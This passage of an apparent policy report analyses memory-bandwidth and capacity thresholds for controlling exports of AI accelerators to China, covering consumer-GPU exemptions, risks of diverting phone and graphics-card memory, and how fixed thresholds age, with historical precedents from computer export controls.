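Buyers might be able to reverse part of the bandwidth reduction by running the memory faster. If the 6000D's packages are rated for 28 Gb/s, they could supply 1,568 GB/s at full speed. The V2 would pass 1,400 GB/s at 29.2 Gb/s, only 4% above its normal setting. *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2* (Mujtaba, 2026) describes a version that Colorful, a Chinese card maker, designed for overclocking. A rule based on shipped speed would not cover these increases, and one based on the highest speed a buyer could reach would be difficult to test. A government could instead set the legal limit 10% below the bandwidth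 it wants to prevent.

### The exclusion for chips "not designed or marketed" for data centres

The RTX 5090 exceeds 1,400 GB/s, but the bills would exempt it because Nvidia sells it for gaming. BIS introduced this exclusion in October 2023, when it tightened its limits on processors. A chip that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres is exempt from the processor controls if its TPP is below 4,800. If its TPP is 4,800 or above, the controls apply, but the exporter can notify BIS and use a licence exception.

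The SAFE Chips Act would exempt consumer chips from its own ban no matter how powerful they are, and the AI OVERWATCH Act has nearly the same wording. Neither would repeal the 2023 rule. But the exemption depends partly on a product's name and advertising, which would give makers a strong reason to sell AI hardware as consumer hardware.

*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, examined this risk before the RTX 5090 existed. It modelled how many consumer graphics processors (GPUs) a Chinese buyer could stockpile by 2035 in three scenarios. A well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or millions, although better enforcement could cut the number to about a third. High-end consumer GPUs cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and offered three to six times as much theoretical computing power for the money.

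IAPS nevertheless expected consumer GPUs to stay behind data-centre GPUs, which it estimated would train large models about three times as fast in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035. It thought the stockpile of consumer GPUs would probably supply no more than a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips, enough to reproduce GPT-4 quickly but not to keep pace with the frontier. IAPS considered drivers, card dimensions and missing warranties to be problems that good engineers could solve, but expected lower speed and memory bandwidth to remain disadvantages.

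The bandwidth gap has widened since then. Nvidia's H100 has 3.3 times the memory bandwidth of the RTX 4090, the gaming card of its generation, and the B200 has about 4.5 times the bandwidth of the RTX 5090. For frontier training, this supports IAPS's forecast.

Inference demand has been much stronger than the study's main scenario suggested. In September 2026 Nvidia launched the RTX Pro 5500 Workstation Edition, with the same processor configuration as the RTX 5090 and 84 GB of GDDR7. Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 3 million of the cards. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* relayed a later report of $70 billion in Chinese orders. At the reported $11,000 each, that is about 6.4 million cards.

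If Nvidia could deliver them all, they would hold more than five times as much memory as Huawei's entire 2026 production of the Ascend 950PR. But Nvidia expected to supply only about 1% of them over the following few months. Buyers may also have ordered more than they needed, hoping to get a larger share. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, found that Chinese firms were running short of both compliant cards and rented computing power abroad.

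The orders show that Chinese firms want GDDR7 cards in large numbers even though each is much slower than a Blackwell accelerator with HBM. A bandwidth threshold restricts the speed of each card's memory but not the number of cards sold, which the January rule addresses with its 50% cap. The threshold also doesn't control where the cards are used, and the three companies ordering these "workstation" cards run some of China's largest data centres. The card's 84 GB implies a 448-bit bus, which would carry 1,568 GB/s at 28 Gb/s per pin. Under a limit of 1,400 GB/s, Nvidia would have to run the memory below 25 Gb/s per pin or rely on the marketing exclusion.

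IAPS advised BIS to keep the exclusion for now because nobody had proposed a technical definition that GPU makers could not easily game. It hoped BIS would eventually replace the exclusion with such a definition, and that makers would design consumer GPUs to be more distinct.

Combining total bandwidth with total capacity nearly separates AI products from consumer devices, at least for current products. A rule covering devices with more than 1,300 GB/s and more than 40 GB would cover every AI product in the table except the L20, and none of the consumer devices. The RTX 5090 has too little memory to meet the second condition, while the Mac Studio and AMD's PC have too little bandwidth to meet the first. The rule would not depend on what Nvidia called a card. Workstation cards for engineers and film studios would need licences, but that market is far smaller than gaming.

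Makers could still design around it. A 96 GB card limited to 1,299 GB/s would pass, with 19% less bandwidth than the server RTX PRO 6000. Nvidia could also sell a 40 GB card with the RTX 5090's full bandwidth. These cuts are larger than those needed to avoid most package tests, but they would not make the cards useless.

The capacity condition is also easier to get around after sale than the bandwidth condition. IAPS cites news reports of Chinese workshops fitting consumer GPUs with better memory, and GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found repair shops salvaging chips from banned cards. An RTX 5090 rebuilt like the 48 GB RTX 4090s could have 64 GB using ordinary 2 GB packages, which this approach doesn't restrict.

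### Processors from companies outside the control

A device limit works only on companies that comply with it. Nvidia, AMD and Intel need US licences to sell in China, and BIS can inspect their products before export, but Huawei needs no US licence to sell an Ascend 950PR to a Chinese customer. If GDDR and LPDDR stay uncontrolled, Huawei can buy as many memory packages as it can afford and connect them to its own processors on a bus of any width.

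The United States can partly close this gap through chip factories, by presuming that advanced processors are controlled data-centre chips. This presumption keeps Huawei from openly using TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors. But Chinese factories don't face the same pressure to refuse Huawei's orders, and they can probably make enough dies to fill them. Smuggling also weakens the device limit. Faisal reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators that computers with Nvidia chips were reaching China illegally.

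The 1,400 GB/s limit also keeps Nvidia's cards below the memory bandwidth of Huawei's LPDDR-class chip, which reaches 1,600 GB/s. This could push Chinese buyers towards Huawei and increase Huawei's demand for memory, though orders for the RTX Pro 5500 suggest that many would still prefer Nvidia. To slow Huawei's own production, a government would have to restrict the memory, the processor dies or the equipment used to make them.

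In an AI treaty, member states could apply the same limit to chips they design themselves. Inspectors could calculate a card's bandwidth from its bus width and memory part numbers, then run a test program to check it. But Huawei could bring the 950PR below 1,400 GB/s by slowing its memory by about 13%, then make up the lost bandwidth by building about 15% more chips. The treaty would therefore also have to limit how many chips each member makes.

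## Exempting memory inside consumer goods

To slow Huawei's own accelerator production, a government could set a memory threshold low enough to cover consumer parts and then exempt consumer uses. The US rule on HBM has a similar exemption for memory already built into another product. For GDDR and LPDDR, the same exemption would spare people who buy finished phones but not the factories that make them, which receive memory as separate packages. Most of those factories are in or near China, and they would need a further exemption, which a government could police much more easily for GDDR7 than for LPDDR.

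The estimates below are calculations, and they rest on rough assumptions about where factories assemble devices.

### The stand-alone rule

Entry 3A090.c covers HBM only before a company builds it into a processor package, board or device. After that, only the controls on the larger product apply, which the Bureau of Industry and Security considered sufficient. An accelerator with HBM still needs a licence if its processor is powerful enough, but a network switch with the same memory may not need one.

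BIS has separate entries for computers and other goods that contain a controlled processor, so installing the chip in a server does not exempt it from control. BIS decided not to extend those entries to goods that contain controlled HBM. A threshold covering LPDDR5X would need the same exclusion for finished goods, or exporters would have to check the memory in every phone and laptop they ship.

The stand-alone rule suits HBM because companies join most of it to processors outside mainland China, mainly in Taiwan. Few makers of consumer products need loose HBM stacks in China, so the rule can block those shipments with little effect on consumers.

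### The temporary general licence

BIS expected some companies to handle HBM in China, so it added HBM to a temporary general licence, which companies can use without applying. The licence lets foreign-owned plants in China assemble, test and distribute advanced chips for customers elsewhere. BIS also added a provision for HBM because some of it might go into consumer electronics. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 736*, companies can use HBM in any country once it is inside a product that is not itself a controlled chip or computer.

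It is unclear whether a Chinese device maker could use this provision. The text does not require the maker to be foreign, but BIS presented the provision only as a change to the condition on final use. The licence, as it stood in February 2025, also may not have covered HBM if read literally, although BIS clearly meant it to. It waived only one licence requirement, and BIS's 2024 rule had excluded HBM from that requirement and given it a separate one.

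The licence may also have ended early. BIS set 31 December 2026 as the expiry date for HBM, but a rule from October 2023 had already scheduled the relevant text to lapse on 1 January 2026. eCFR's *Recent Changes* (2026), the official log of changes to federal regulations, records that two October 2023 provisions in the same part expired that day. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 736*, a copy of the regulations checked in May 2026, shows only "[Reserved]" where the licence used to be.

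BIS probably did not intend this, since it chose the later date after writing the older rule. But it does not appear to have restored or extended the licence. Neither its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing* (2026) nor its November rule amends the part of the regulations that contained the licence. Unless BIS acts before the end of December, the licence will have expired under either reading.

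Losing the temporary licence should do little harm for HBM, because foreign companies with plants in China can still apply for ordinary licences under BIS's presumption of approval. A similar lapse for LPDDR could stop phone factories from receiving memory. A government that controlled LPDDR would do better to write the exemption into the definition of the controlled item than to rely on a temporary licence.

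### Why phone factories would still need licences

China assembles most of the world's laptops and more than half of its phones. Vietnam and India assemble much of the rest, and Chinese factories also make many graphics cards. A Samsung memory package may therefore be shipped from South Korea to China on its own, put into a phone there, and exported again inside the phone. The stand-alone rule would exempt the phone's export but not the package's shipment to China.

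SK Hynix also makes DRAM in Wuxi, China, so some foreign memory never crosses the Chinese border before assembly. US controls can still apply, because they cover transfers within a country as well as exports.

If BIS's licensing policy for HBM were applied to LPDDR5X, the presumption of denial for Chinese buyers would cut off Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Lenovo from foreign memory, including memory for devices they sell abroad. This would be a bigger problem than the paperwork. Apple could probably get licences for its suppliers' factories, or move more assembly to India, where a foreign company would not need a licence under the HBM model.

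### Licences for named device makers

A government could instead publish a list of device makers that can receive controlled memory without a separate licence for each shipment. BIS has used such lists before. Its validated end-user programme approves particular companies' sites in advance, and its rules for chip factories treat "approved" and "authorized" chip designers more favourably than others, as Morrison Foerster explain.

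A relatively short list of companies could cover most phones, because a handful of companies sell most of them. But the memory often goes to a contract manufacturer such as Foxconn, which assembles iPhones but also builds AI servers. A listing should therefore name the device and factory as well as the company.

Some brands also have reasons to want memory for AI, because Lenovo makes servers as well as laptops and Huawei makes accelerators as well as phones. Huawei is already on the Entity List, which names companies that need licences to receive US technology. Under a related rule on foreign-made goods, SK Hynix and Samsung also need a licence to sell Huawei memory made with US technology. For Huawei, a threshold on LPDDR would therefore matter mainly for memory it got through other buyers.

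A 2023 teardown of Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone found LPDDR5 from SK Hynix, which had said it no longer did business with Huawei. The memory could have come from an old stockpile or an intermediary. AI Frontiers reports a much larger case of stockpiling, in which Huawei and Baidu amassed 6 million Samsung HBM stacks before BIS announced the December 2024 control. Chinese companies reportedly bought another 7 million in the month before the control took effect.

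### Quantity limits

A limit on how much memory each listed company can buy would make diversion harder. The 50% cap in BIS's January 2026 rule is a partial precedent. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that exporters can apply the cap to units or to total computing performance.

A limit on the number of memory packages would encourage buyers to order packages with more capacity. A limit on total gigabytes would prevent that, but a company could still order many small, fast packages for their bandwidth. A government would need to limit both the number of packages and the total gigabytes.

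It would also have to allow for sales growth. Suppose a company made 50 million phones last year, each with one 64-pin LPDDR5X package at 10.7 Gb/s, and could buy 5% more packages this year. If its sales stayed flat, it would have 2.5 million spare packages. Nineteen packages would match the 1,600 GB/s bandwidth of Huawei's Ascend 950PR and exceed its 128 GB capacity, so the spares could supply about 130,000 such accelerators. But a 5% margin could be too small for an honest company whose new phone sold well.

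Small buyers need a different arrangement because they often buy from distributors. A government could let each of them buy up to 1,000 packages a year, enough for about 50 accelerators. A state seeking memory for 750,000 accelerators would then need more than 14,000 front companies. The allowance would help repair shops and makers of specialised computers without weakening the control much.

### Matching memory to finished devices

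License Exception HBM, which covers the less advanced kinds of HBM, already requires companies to account for the memory they ship. BIS's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* requires a direct sale to the chip's designer and excludes distributors. Shipments can pass through another company only if the packaging site has hired it to handle freight or customs.

If the packaging site's owner is from the United States or a listed partner, the site confirms in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the finished chips to the designer. Any other site must return the chips to the exporter, who counts the HBM units inside. If that count differs from the number shipped by more than 1%, the exporter must stop dealing with the designer or site involved until it resolves the discrepancy. If it cannot, it must report the discrepancy to BIS within 60 days of finding it.

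The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected the exception to produce only ten extra notifications a year, but the consumer trade is much larger. If 300 factories each month compared the memory they received with the devices they made, they would produce 3,600 counts a year. If one in fifty were off by more than 1%, investigators would have 72 cases. That is a lot more work, but large companies already track their parts, and a well-funded agency could handle it. AI Frontiers describes BIS as short of resources and supports a budget request of $303 million, a 60% increase.

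The return requirement could not work for phones, because Samsung cannot take back more than a hundred million of them to count the memory, so written confirmation would have to be enough. Under the HBM conditions, BIS would probably accept written confirmation from Foxconn, which is Taiwanese, but not from Luxshare or BYD, Chinese companies that also assemble phones.

The 1% tolerance would be a more serious weakness. The table estimates how much memory the tolerance would leave unexplained if a government controlled the LPDDR5X and GDDR7 in higher-end consumer devices. The estimates assume that China assembles 60% of phones and 75% of laptops and graphics cards, and that a quarter of phones and laptops and half of graphics cards have controlled memory. They also assume one memory package per phone, two per laptop and six per graphics card. The last column gives the number of accelerators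 that 1% of the memory could supply with at least 128 GB and 1,600 GB/s each.

| Device | Controlled packages used in China each year | 1% of those packages | Packages per accelerator | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 188 million | 1.9 million | 19 | 99,000 |
| Laptops | 75 million | 750,000 | 21 | 36,000 |
| Graphics cards | 90 million | 900,000 | 64 | 14,000 |
| Total | 353 million | 3.5 million | – | 149,000 |

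The total is about a fifth of Huawei's estimated 2026 production of the 950PR. This is an upper estimate, because factories lose some packages to defects and repairs, and a diverter would need help from many companies. But those ordinary losses make it hard to lower the tolerance much without causing false alarms.

GDDR7 shipments are easier to match to consumer devices than LPDDR shipments because Nvidia makes nearly all the consumer processors that use GDDR7. For example, if Nvidia sold 1 million processors for 12 GB RTX 5070 laptops and 200,000 for RTX 5090 laptops, the laptop makers would need 5.6 million 3 GB packages. A government could compare Nvidia's sales with the memory makers' shipments without counting laptops. If 1% of the packages were unaccounted for, those 56,000 packages would be enough for only 1,750 cards with 96 GB each.

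This check would make a 2 GB limit on GDDR7 packages much more practical, since gaming laptops are the main consumer products the limit would affect. LPDDR has no equivalent check, because Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek, Intel, AMD and several Chinese companies all design processors that use it.

### How exempt imports could free Chinese memory

Even perfect matching would not stop China from using exempt imports to free its own LPDDR for AI. Xiaomi could put Samsung memory in phones that would otherwise have used memory from CXMT. CXMT could then sell that memory to Huawei, even though every imported package would end up in a phone, as the exemption required.

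Huawei's estimated 750,000 950PRs would need about 14 million packages at 19 each, as many as go into 14 million phones, or just over 1% of a year's phone sales. The swap would work only if CXMT made enough packages with the right speed and capacity, but it already makes LPDDR at 10.7 Gb/s. To prevent the swap, a government would have to limit China's total imports, which would bring back the burden on phone makers that the exemption was meant to remove. GDDR7 doesn't have this problem as long as China depends on foreign suppliers for it.

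### Recovering memory from finished goods

Exempting finished products also gives buyers a reason to import them for the memory inside. AI Frontiers reports that in late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies loosely attached Samsung HBM stacks to very simple processors, so that the product appeared to comply with the control but Chinese buyers could easily remove the memory.

SemiAnalysis thinks this trade has stopped because the companies' revenues have returned to normal. That evidence is indirect, and AI Frontiers considers further attempts likely because foreign HBM is much better than China's. It wants BIS to warn chipmakers and packaging firms about orders for HBM in an easily removable form, and Congress to reward whistleblowers.

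An exemption for finished goods should exclude products that serve mainly as containers for memory. A government could ask whether the product works as sold and whether memory accounts for most of its value. The value test would need care during a shortage, when memory could make up much of the price of an ordinary PC with 128 GB.

Removing memory from genuine phones is a poor way to supply an accelerator factory. A buyer would need 19 flagship phones for each accelerator in the 950PR's class, which at $700 a phone would cost more than $13,000 before any work begins. Discarded phones cost less but usually have older, slower memory in many different packages. There appears to be no public evidence that anyone has built accelerators this way in large numbers.

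Buyers of gaming cards have more reason to keep the processor and memory together. In late 2023, as the United States was tightening its limits on the RTX 4090, press reports from China showed workshops moving the card's processor and memory to boards better suited to servers. Other workshops later sold versions with 48 GB of memory. The reports establish that converted cards have a market but give no reliable total.

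A control on stand-alone memory could slow the second kind of conversion. An RTX 4090 has twelve 2 GB packages, and the 48 GB version needs twelve more. Workshops that could not buy the extra packages separately would have to take them from another card, so each conversion would use up two gaming cards. This would make the converted cards much more expensive and leave fewer processors in use. A control that covered only packages above 2 GB would not have this effect.

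Memory removed from a device would probably count legally as stand-alone memory again, and selling it within China could require a US licence. But BIS cannot inspect Chinese workshops without permission, so it would have to watch for unusual exports of finished goods.

### Would anyone notice large-scale misuse?

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that an AI treaty could probably exempt consumer GPUs. They study a proposed security processor that would let the owner of an AI chip prove how the chip had been used. Their treaty would require registration of AI chips and inspection of data centres, but neither for gaming PCs.

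Aarne and Petrie expect inspectors and intelligence agencies to notice quickly if a state or large company used consumer GPUs on a large scale. They also doubt that enough of these GPUs exist for a large stockpile, and a buyer's effort would become more obvious as its share grew. If necessary, inspectors could ask distributors to prove that a random sample of GPUs went to ordinary consumers. Small groups could still get some computing power, but Aarne and Petrie think these groups would have trouble obtaining the weights of powerful models.

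In April 2025 they wrote, as a supporting point, that major companies did not exploit the low cost of consumer GPUs, for legal and practical reasons. That point is now weaker, because Chinese technology companies have since ordered millions of RTX Pro 5500s, close relatives of the RTX 5090. The orders show that large buyers will use such hardware when better chips are scarce. They do not refute the argument about detection, since they were reported within weeks.

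Under a treaty, the argument about inspections also applies to memory, because accelerators end up in data centres whatever memory they use. It does not work for an export control aimed at China, where US inspectors cannot visit data centres and Huawei's accelerators are legal.

The argument about limited stocks extends to GDDR7 but not to LPDDR. On the assumptions in the table, consumer graphics cards use about 120 million GDDR7 packages a year worldwide. Supplying 750,000 accelerators with 128 GB each would take 48 million 2 GB packages, or 40% of that total, which memory makers would surely notice. The same number of accelerators would need only about 3.5% of the controlled LPDDR5X packages that go into phones and laptops, and memory makers could mistake an order of that size for demand from a successful new phone.

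Random checks could make up for some of this difference. If buyers had diverted 1% of all packages, inspectors who traced 300 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one diverted package. The sample does not have to grow with the size of the market. But the device maker would have to record an identity for each package, and inspectors would have to see the finished device or reliable evidence of its sale. They would also need a way to tell diverted packages from those the factory had scrapped.

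## How fixed thresholds age and how they can be revised

Whatever exemptions a government adds, consumer memory will eventually overtake any fixed threshold. The best phone and gaming memory has become about 14% faster each year. At that rate, a threshold set a third above today's best consumer memory would start to cover new consumer products in a little over two years.

Phones and gaming cards give nearly the same rate. The best phone package delivered 68 GB/s in 2022 and delivers 114 GB/s in 2026. Nvidia's top gaming card of 2022, the RTX 4090, had memory running at 21 Gb/s per pin, according to TweakTown's *Samsung shows off next-gen GDDR7 at 32Gbps*, and its successor reached 28 Gb/s in early 2025. If the rate holds, the life of a threshold is:

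years = ln(threshold ÷ today's best product) ÷ ln(1.14)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A threshold at twice the level of today's best product would last 5.3 years.

Memory speeds rise in steps. The RTX 5090's memory transfers data a third faster per pin than the RTX 4090's, and an LPDDR6 package has about a third more bandwidth than the fastest LPDDR5X package. A threshold can therefore cover no consumer products for two years and then cover a whole generation of them at once.

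The forecasts and threshold tests below are calculations from these rates and from published specifications.

### The GDDR7 roadmap

Memory makers have announced GDDR7 that is much faster than the memory in any card on sale. TrendForce's *Micron Enters 3GB GDDR7 Race* (2026) gives top speeds of 36 Gb/s for Micron, 40 for SK Hynix and 42.5 for Samsung. It also reports that SK Hynix is developing parts that reach the standard's limit of 48 Gb/s.

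Mass production is well behind these speeds. In April 2026 Micron was mass-producing its 3 GB package at 28 Gb/s and only sampling the 32 Gb/s version. Wccftech's *Samsung Officially Starts Mass Producing 24 Gb GDDR7 Memory Chips* reports that Samsung was mass-producing 3 GB packages at 28 Gb/s while customers tested samples at 32 and 36 Gb/s.

Wccftech's *Micron Confirms 24Gb GDDR7 Modules With 36 Gbps Speeds* predicted that graphics cards would use faster memory by the first half of 2027. That date now looks too early for gaming cards, since Nvidia has reportedly delayed its next series. If that series raises memory speed by another third, its memory will run at 37 to 40 Gb/s.

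AI products may get the faster grades before gaming cards do. Micron has said its GDDR7 above 40 Gb/s will suit "certain future AI systems", according to TweakTown's *Micron ships 11Gbps HBM4, working on HBM4E, and is ready with GDDR7*. If so, a cutoff at 36 Gb/s might separate AI memory from gaming memory for a year or so, until the next gaming cards arrived. It would still miss the AI cards that use 28 Gb/s memory today.

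Larger packages could reach cheap cards before expensive ones. TrendForce reports a rumour that Nvidia is considering an RTX 5050, the cheapest desktop card in its series, with three 3 GB packages. A 2 GB limit would then cover that card's memory but not the memory in Nvidia's most powerful current gaming card.

### The LPDDR6 roadmap

LPDDR6 starts at about the top speed of LPDDR5X. *JEDEC releases LPDDR6 standard* (Ali, 2025) gives a range of 10,667 to 14,400 MT/s for LPDDR6. At those speeds, a phone package with four of JEDEC's 24-pin connections delivers 114 to 154 GB/s of usable data.

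China's CXMT was the first to announce mass production of LPDDR6. TechNode's *CXMT starts LPDDR6 mass production for Xiaomi’s upcoming 18 Fold* (2026) dates the announcement to 29 August and the phone's launch to September. Weeks earlier, *CXMT-SK Hynix LPDDR6 race shifts to yields, customers and capacity* (Li, 2026) had expected limited production around the end of the year.

Samsung and SK Hynix may still have faster LPDDR6 than CXMT. 凤凰网's *韩媒：长鑫LPDDR6量产在即 三星与海力士倍感压力* (2026), a Chinese summary of Korean press coverage, reports a top speed of 12.8 Gb/s for CXMT's LPDDR6 and 14.4 Gb/s for the versions the two Korean companies are developing.

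Ordinary phones will take longer to switch. 권 cites a forecast by the research firm Omdia that LPDDR6 will make up 3% of LPDDR shipments in 2027 and 39% in 2030. AI servers may also switch later, because SK Hynix is aiming for volume production of its LPDDR6 server modules only in 2028, according to TweakTown. A rule written now to cover LPDDR6 could therefore restrict mainly expensive phones for its first two years. LPDDR6X, a faster version, may be an exception. Shaik (2026), in *Qualcomm chips could use Samsung's LPDDR6X memory next year*, relays a report that Samsung has sent samples to Qualcomm, which could use the memory in data-centre systems in 2027.

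Server and phone memory may come to differ more in capacity per data pin. JEDEC (2026) plans a mode in which each die uses only six data pins, so that more dies can share a package. A 2 GB die has 0.08 GB per pin on the usual 24 pins and 0.33 GB per pin on six. Phone makers have little reason to use this mode, because they need as much bandwidth as possible from one package. A limit of 1 GB per pin could therefore last longer than a limit on speed, though accelerators can still work with less memory per pin than phones have.

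### When consumer products would cross

The table applies these roadmaps to cutoffs for packages and finished devices. It assumes that Nvidia's next gaming series will arrive in 2027 or 2028, but Nvidia has not confirmed this timing.

| Cutoff | First consumer products above it | When more ordinary products would follow |
|---|---|---|
| LPDDR package above 80 GB/s | Flagship phones, already | Around 2030, as LPDDR6 spreads |
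| Package density above 0.66 GB/s per mm² | RTX 5090, already | Phones with LPDDR6 above 10.7 Gb/s, from about 2027 |
| GDDR above 32 Gb/s per pin | Next gaming series, 2027 or 2028 | In the same series |
| GDDR7 package above 2 GB | Gaming laptops, already | When 3 GB packages become cheap enough, perhaps 2027 or 2028 |
| Device at or above 1,400 GB/s | RTX 5090, already | Cards in the RTX 5080's class, around 2030 |
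| Device above 1,300 GB/s and 40 GB | RTX 5090's successor, if it has 3 GB packages | After 2030 |
| Package density above 2 GB/s per mm², the US rule | Perhaps stacked mobile DRAM, from 2028 | Not with ordinary GDDR7 or LPDDR6 |

The result in the density row depends on a small margin. If LPDDR6 comes in a package the same size as today's phone memory, its bandwidth density will be 0.655 GB/s per mm² at 10.7 Gb/s, just under the cutoff, and 0.79 at 12.8 Gb/s, which is above it.

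The RTX 5080 has a 256-bit bus, so its successors would need memory running at about 44 Gb/s per pin to reach 1,400 GB/s. Increasing the card's memory speed by a third would take it from 30 to 40 Gb/s, still below that level. A second increase of a third would take it to 53 Gb/s, beyond the GDDR7 standard. SK Hynix plans a successor to GDDR7 for 2029 to 2031, according to TrendForce.

The combined test on bandwidth and capacity would fail sooner. A new top gaming card with the RTX 5090's bus and sixteen 3 GB packages would have 48 GB, which exceeds the 40 GB limit. Raising the limit to 60 GB would spare that card and still cover every AI card that the 40 GB limit covers, since the smallest of those has 84 GB. But it would also let makers sell accelerators with 60 GB and any amount of bandwidth.

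### Computers and consoles that crossed earlier thresholds

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated export controls through a committee called CoCom. Its lists also covered chips, but its limits on whole computers are the clearer precedent. In the late 1980s, those limits still restricted the sale of desktop computers in the class of IBM's 1984 PC AT to the Soviet bloc. By then, companies in countries outside CoCom were making copies in large numbers. In July 1989, the US Commerce Department ended its controls on these machines because the buyers could get them elsewhere.

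In the 1990s the United States measured computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study that informed the limits set in 1996, argued that a workable threshold must be above the performance of computers that are too common to control and below the performance that important military uses require. If common computers exceed what those military uses require, no workable threshold exists.

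From early 1998, companies had to notify the government ten days before exporting a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to about 50 countries, including China, Russia and India. Officials could then demand a licence. Congress had set this level in law, and the president could raise it only after a 180-day wait.

In July 1999, President Clinton announced that the threshold would rise to 6,500 MTOPS. On 31 August, before the change took effect, Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer that exceeded the old threshold. The new threshold did not take effect until January 2000, so for almost five months a rule meant to limit military risks covered a desktop computer for designers.

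The government then raised the level repeatedly, to 85,000 MTOPS in January 2001 and 190,000 a year later, partly because chips had become faster and partly because officials had accepted that they could not control servers with many ordinary processors. Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, had concluded in December 2000 that controls on single machines were ineffective partly because buyers could link several together. Accelerator designers can similarly get around a limit on individual memory packages by adding more of them.

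Congress also shortened the waiting period to 60 days. In 2006 BIS replaced MTOPS with a new measure that gave specialised vector processors three times the weight of ordinary ones. A better measure can again separate consumer products from sensitive ones when raising the threshold would not.

Japan had a similar problem with Sony's PlayStation 2. In April 2000, a month after the console went on sale there, the trade ministry classed it as a general-purpose product related to conventional weapons. Press reports attributed the decision to the console's fast graphics, which could in theory help guide a missile. Exporters needed permission for shipments worth more than ¥50,000. A console cost ¥39,800, so a traveller could take one abroad without permission but needed it for two. Sony still launched the console in North America that October.

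In both cases, a large company was exporting a finished product under its own name, so the problem was easy to see and the government had a reason to respond. A threshold on memory packages would affect many smaller device makers, each with less influence than Apple or Sony.

### Reviewing the number on a schedule

A law could require BIS to review the threshold every year. If each change then took six months to come into force, a consumer product that exceeded the threshold might stay restricted for up to 18 months. At 14% a year, consumer memory would improve by 22% in that time. A new generation brings a larger jump, so the threshold would need to be at least a third above the best consumer product.

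For LPDDR, that headroom is larger than any difference between AI and consumer memory. A cutoff a third above the fastest LPDDR5X phone package would be about 114 GB/s, while the packages on Intel's accelerator deliver 77 GB/s. The cutoff would age slowly, but it would miss the accelerator from the start. Scheduled review suits a measure on which AI products far exceed consumer ones, such as total memory on a graphics card.

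Reviewers would usually have some warning before a new generation of memory reaches consumer devices. JEDEC published the GDDR7 standard ten months before the first gaming card that used it, and the LPDDR6 standard 14 months before the first phone that used it. BIS could require a special review whenever JEDEC publishes a new standard.

It could also write future increases into the original rule, as it did with the rising transistor limits for chips without HBM. This gives companies certainty, but a fixed schedule can raise the limit too early or too late. If a memory shortage delayed new gaming cards, for example, the limit would rise before consumers needed it to, and only AI buyers would benefit.

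The threshold might also need to fall. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) points out that better algorithms reduce the computing power a dangerous model needs, so a fixed limit becomes too high. The paper suggests lowering the limit when a model matches the performance of earlier models with less computation.

The same reasoning applies to memory. If a new method let developers store a model in half the space without making it worse, a 48 GB card could run a model that now needs 96 GB. As consumer devices gained memory, the capacity limit would have to rise to avoid restricting them, but better software would require a lower limit to keep the control effective. Eventually, the workable range described in the 1995 study would disappear.

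### A line above the best consumer product

A rule could instead define the threshold by a formula, such as 1.25 times the largest memory on any gaming card that sold at least 100,000 units in the previous year. With the RTX 5090 at 32 GB, the limit would be 40 GB. If a 48 GB card replaced it and sold that many units, the limit would rise to 60 GB without a new law.

This would protect consumers almost by definition, though a new flagship could still need a licence in its first year because it would have no sales to count yet. To avoid that, the rule could let makers register a planned product and show its price and expected sales.

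The formula would fail for properties in which consumer products already outperform AI products. A threshold 10% above the RTX 5080's memory speed would be 33 Gb/s, and no AI card on sale has memory that fast. For LPDDR, a threshold just above the best phone package would exempt every known accelerator.

Makers could also raise the limit on purpose. Nvidia could sell 100,000 "gaming" cards with 96 GB at a loss to free all its professional cards from control. A maximum price would make this more expensive. BIS would also need confidential sales figures from Nvidia and its rivals, and would have to decide whether to count large-memory desktops such as Apple's Mac Studio.

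### The rolling technical threshold

A third method ties the threshold to what the target country's own industry can make, without regard to consumers. On 25 August 2025, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), proposed a "rolling technical threshold" for AI chips in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. US companies could sell China chips that were at most marginally better than the best chip China could make at a "commercially relevant scale". BIS would set the threshold each year from an intelligence assessment, using four measures, including memory bandwidth.

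Moolenaar wanted to keep Chinese buyers dependent on US hardware without giving them much better chips than they could get at home. He argued that a threshold tied to US progress, such as a rule allowing sales of the fourth-best US chip, would let Chinese AI advance much faster. His proposal, like the 1989 decision on desktop computers, depends on what the buyer can get without US help.

The proposal is for processors, but a government could apply it to memory. That would probably end the control on LPDDR5X. CXMT has mass-produced LPDDR5X since late 2025, according to 凤凰网. If BIS allowed a 10% margin and analysts judged that CXMT could mass-produce LPDDR5X at 8.8 Gb/s or more, the threshold would be above 9.6 Gb/s, and the 9.6 Gb/s memory that Intel's card appears to use would no longer be controlled.

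It is harder to say whether LPDDR6 would count, because the letter does not define commercially relevant scale. CXMT has announced one phone model, and Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT beats Western chipmakers to announcement of LPDDR6 mass production* cautions that this does not prove CXMT has caught up with its larger rivals. If analysts did count it, the threshold would be about 125 GB/s per package, and foreign LPDDR6 at 14.4 Gb/s would remain controlled. This would mainly deny Chinese phone makers the best memory, since accelerator designers could use more of the slower packages.

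An annual assessment could also be out of date within months. CXMT moved from volume production of LPDDR5X to LPDDR6 in less than a year. The letter cited a Commerce Department projection that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million. The two organisations used different methods, so not all of the difference is growth, but a limit based on the 2025 projection would have been a poor guide to 2026.

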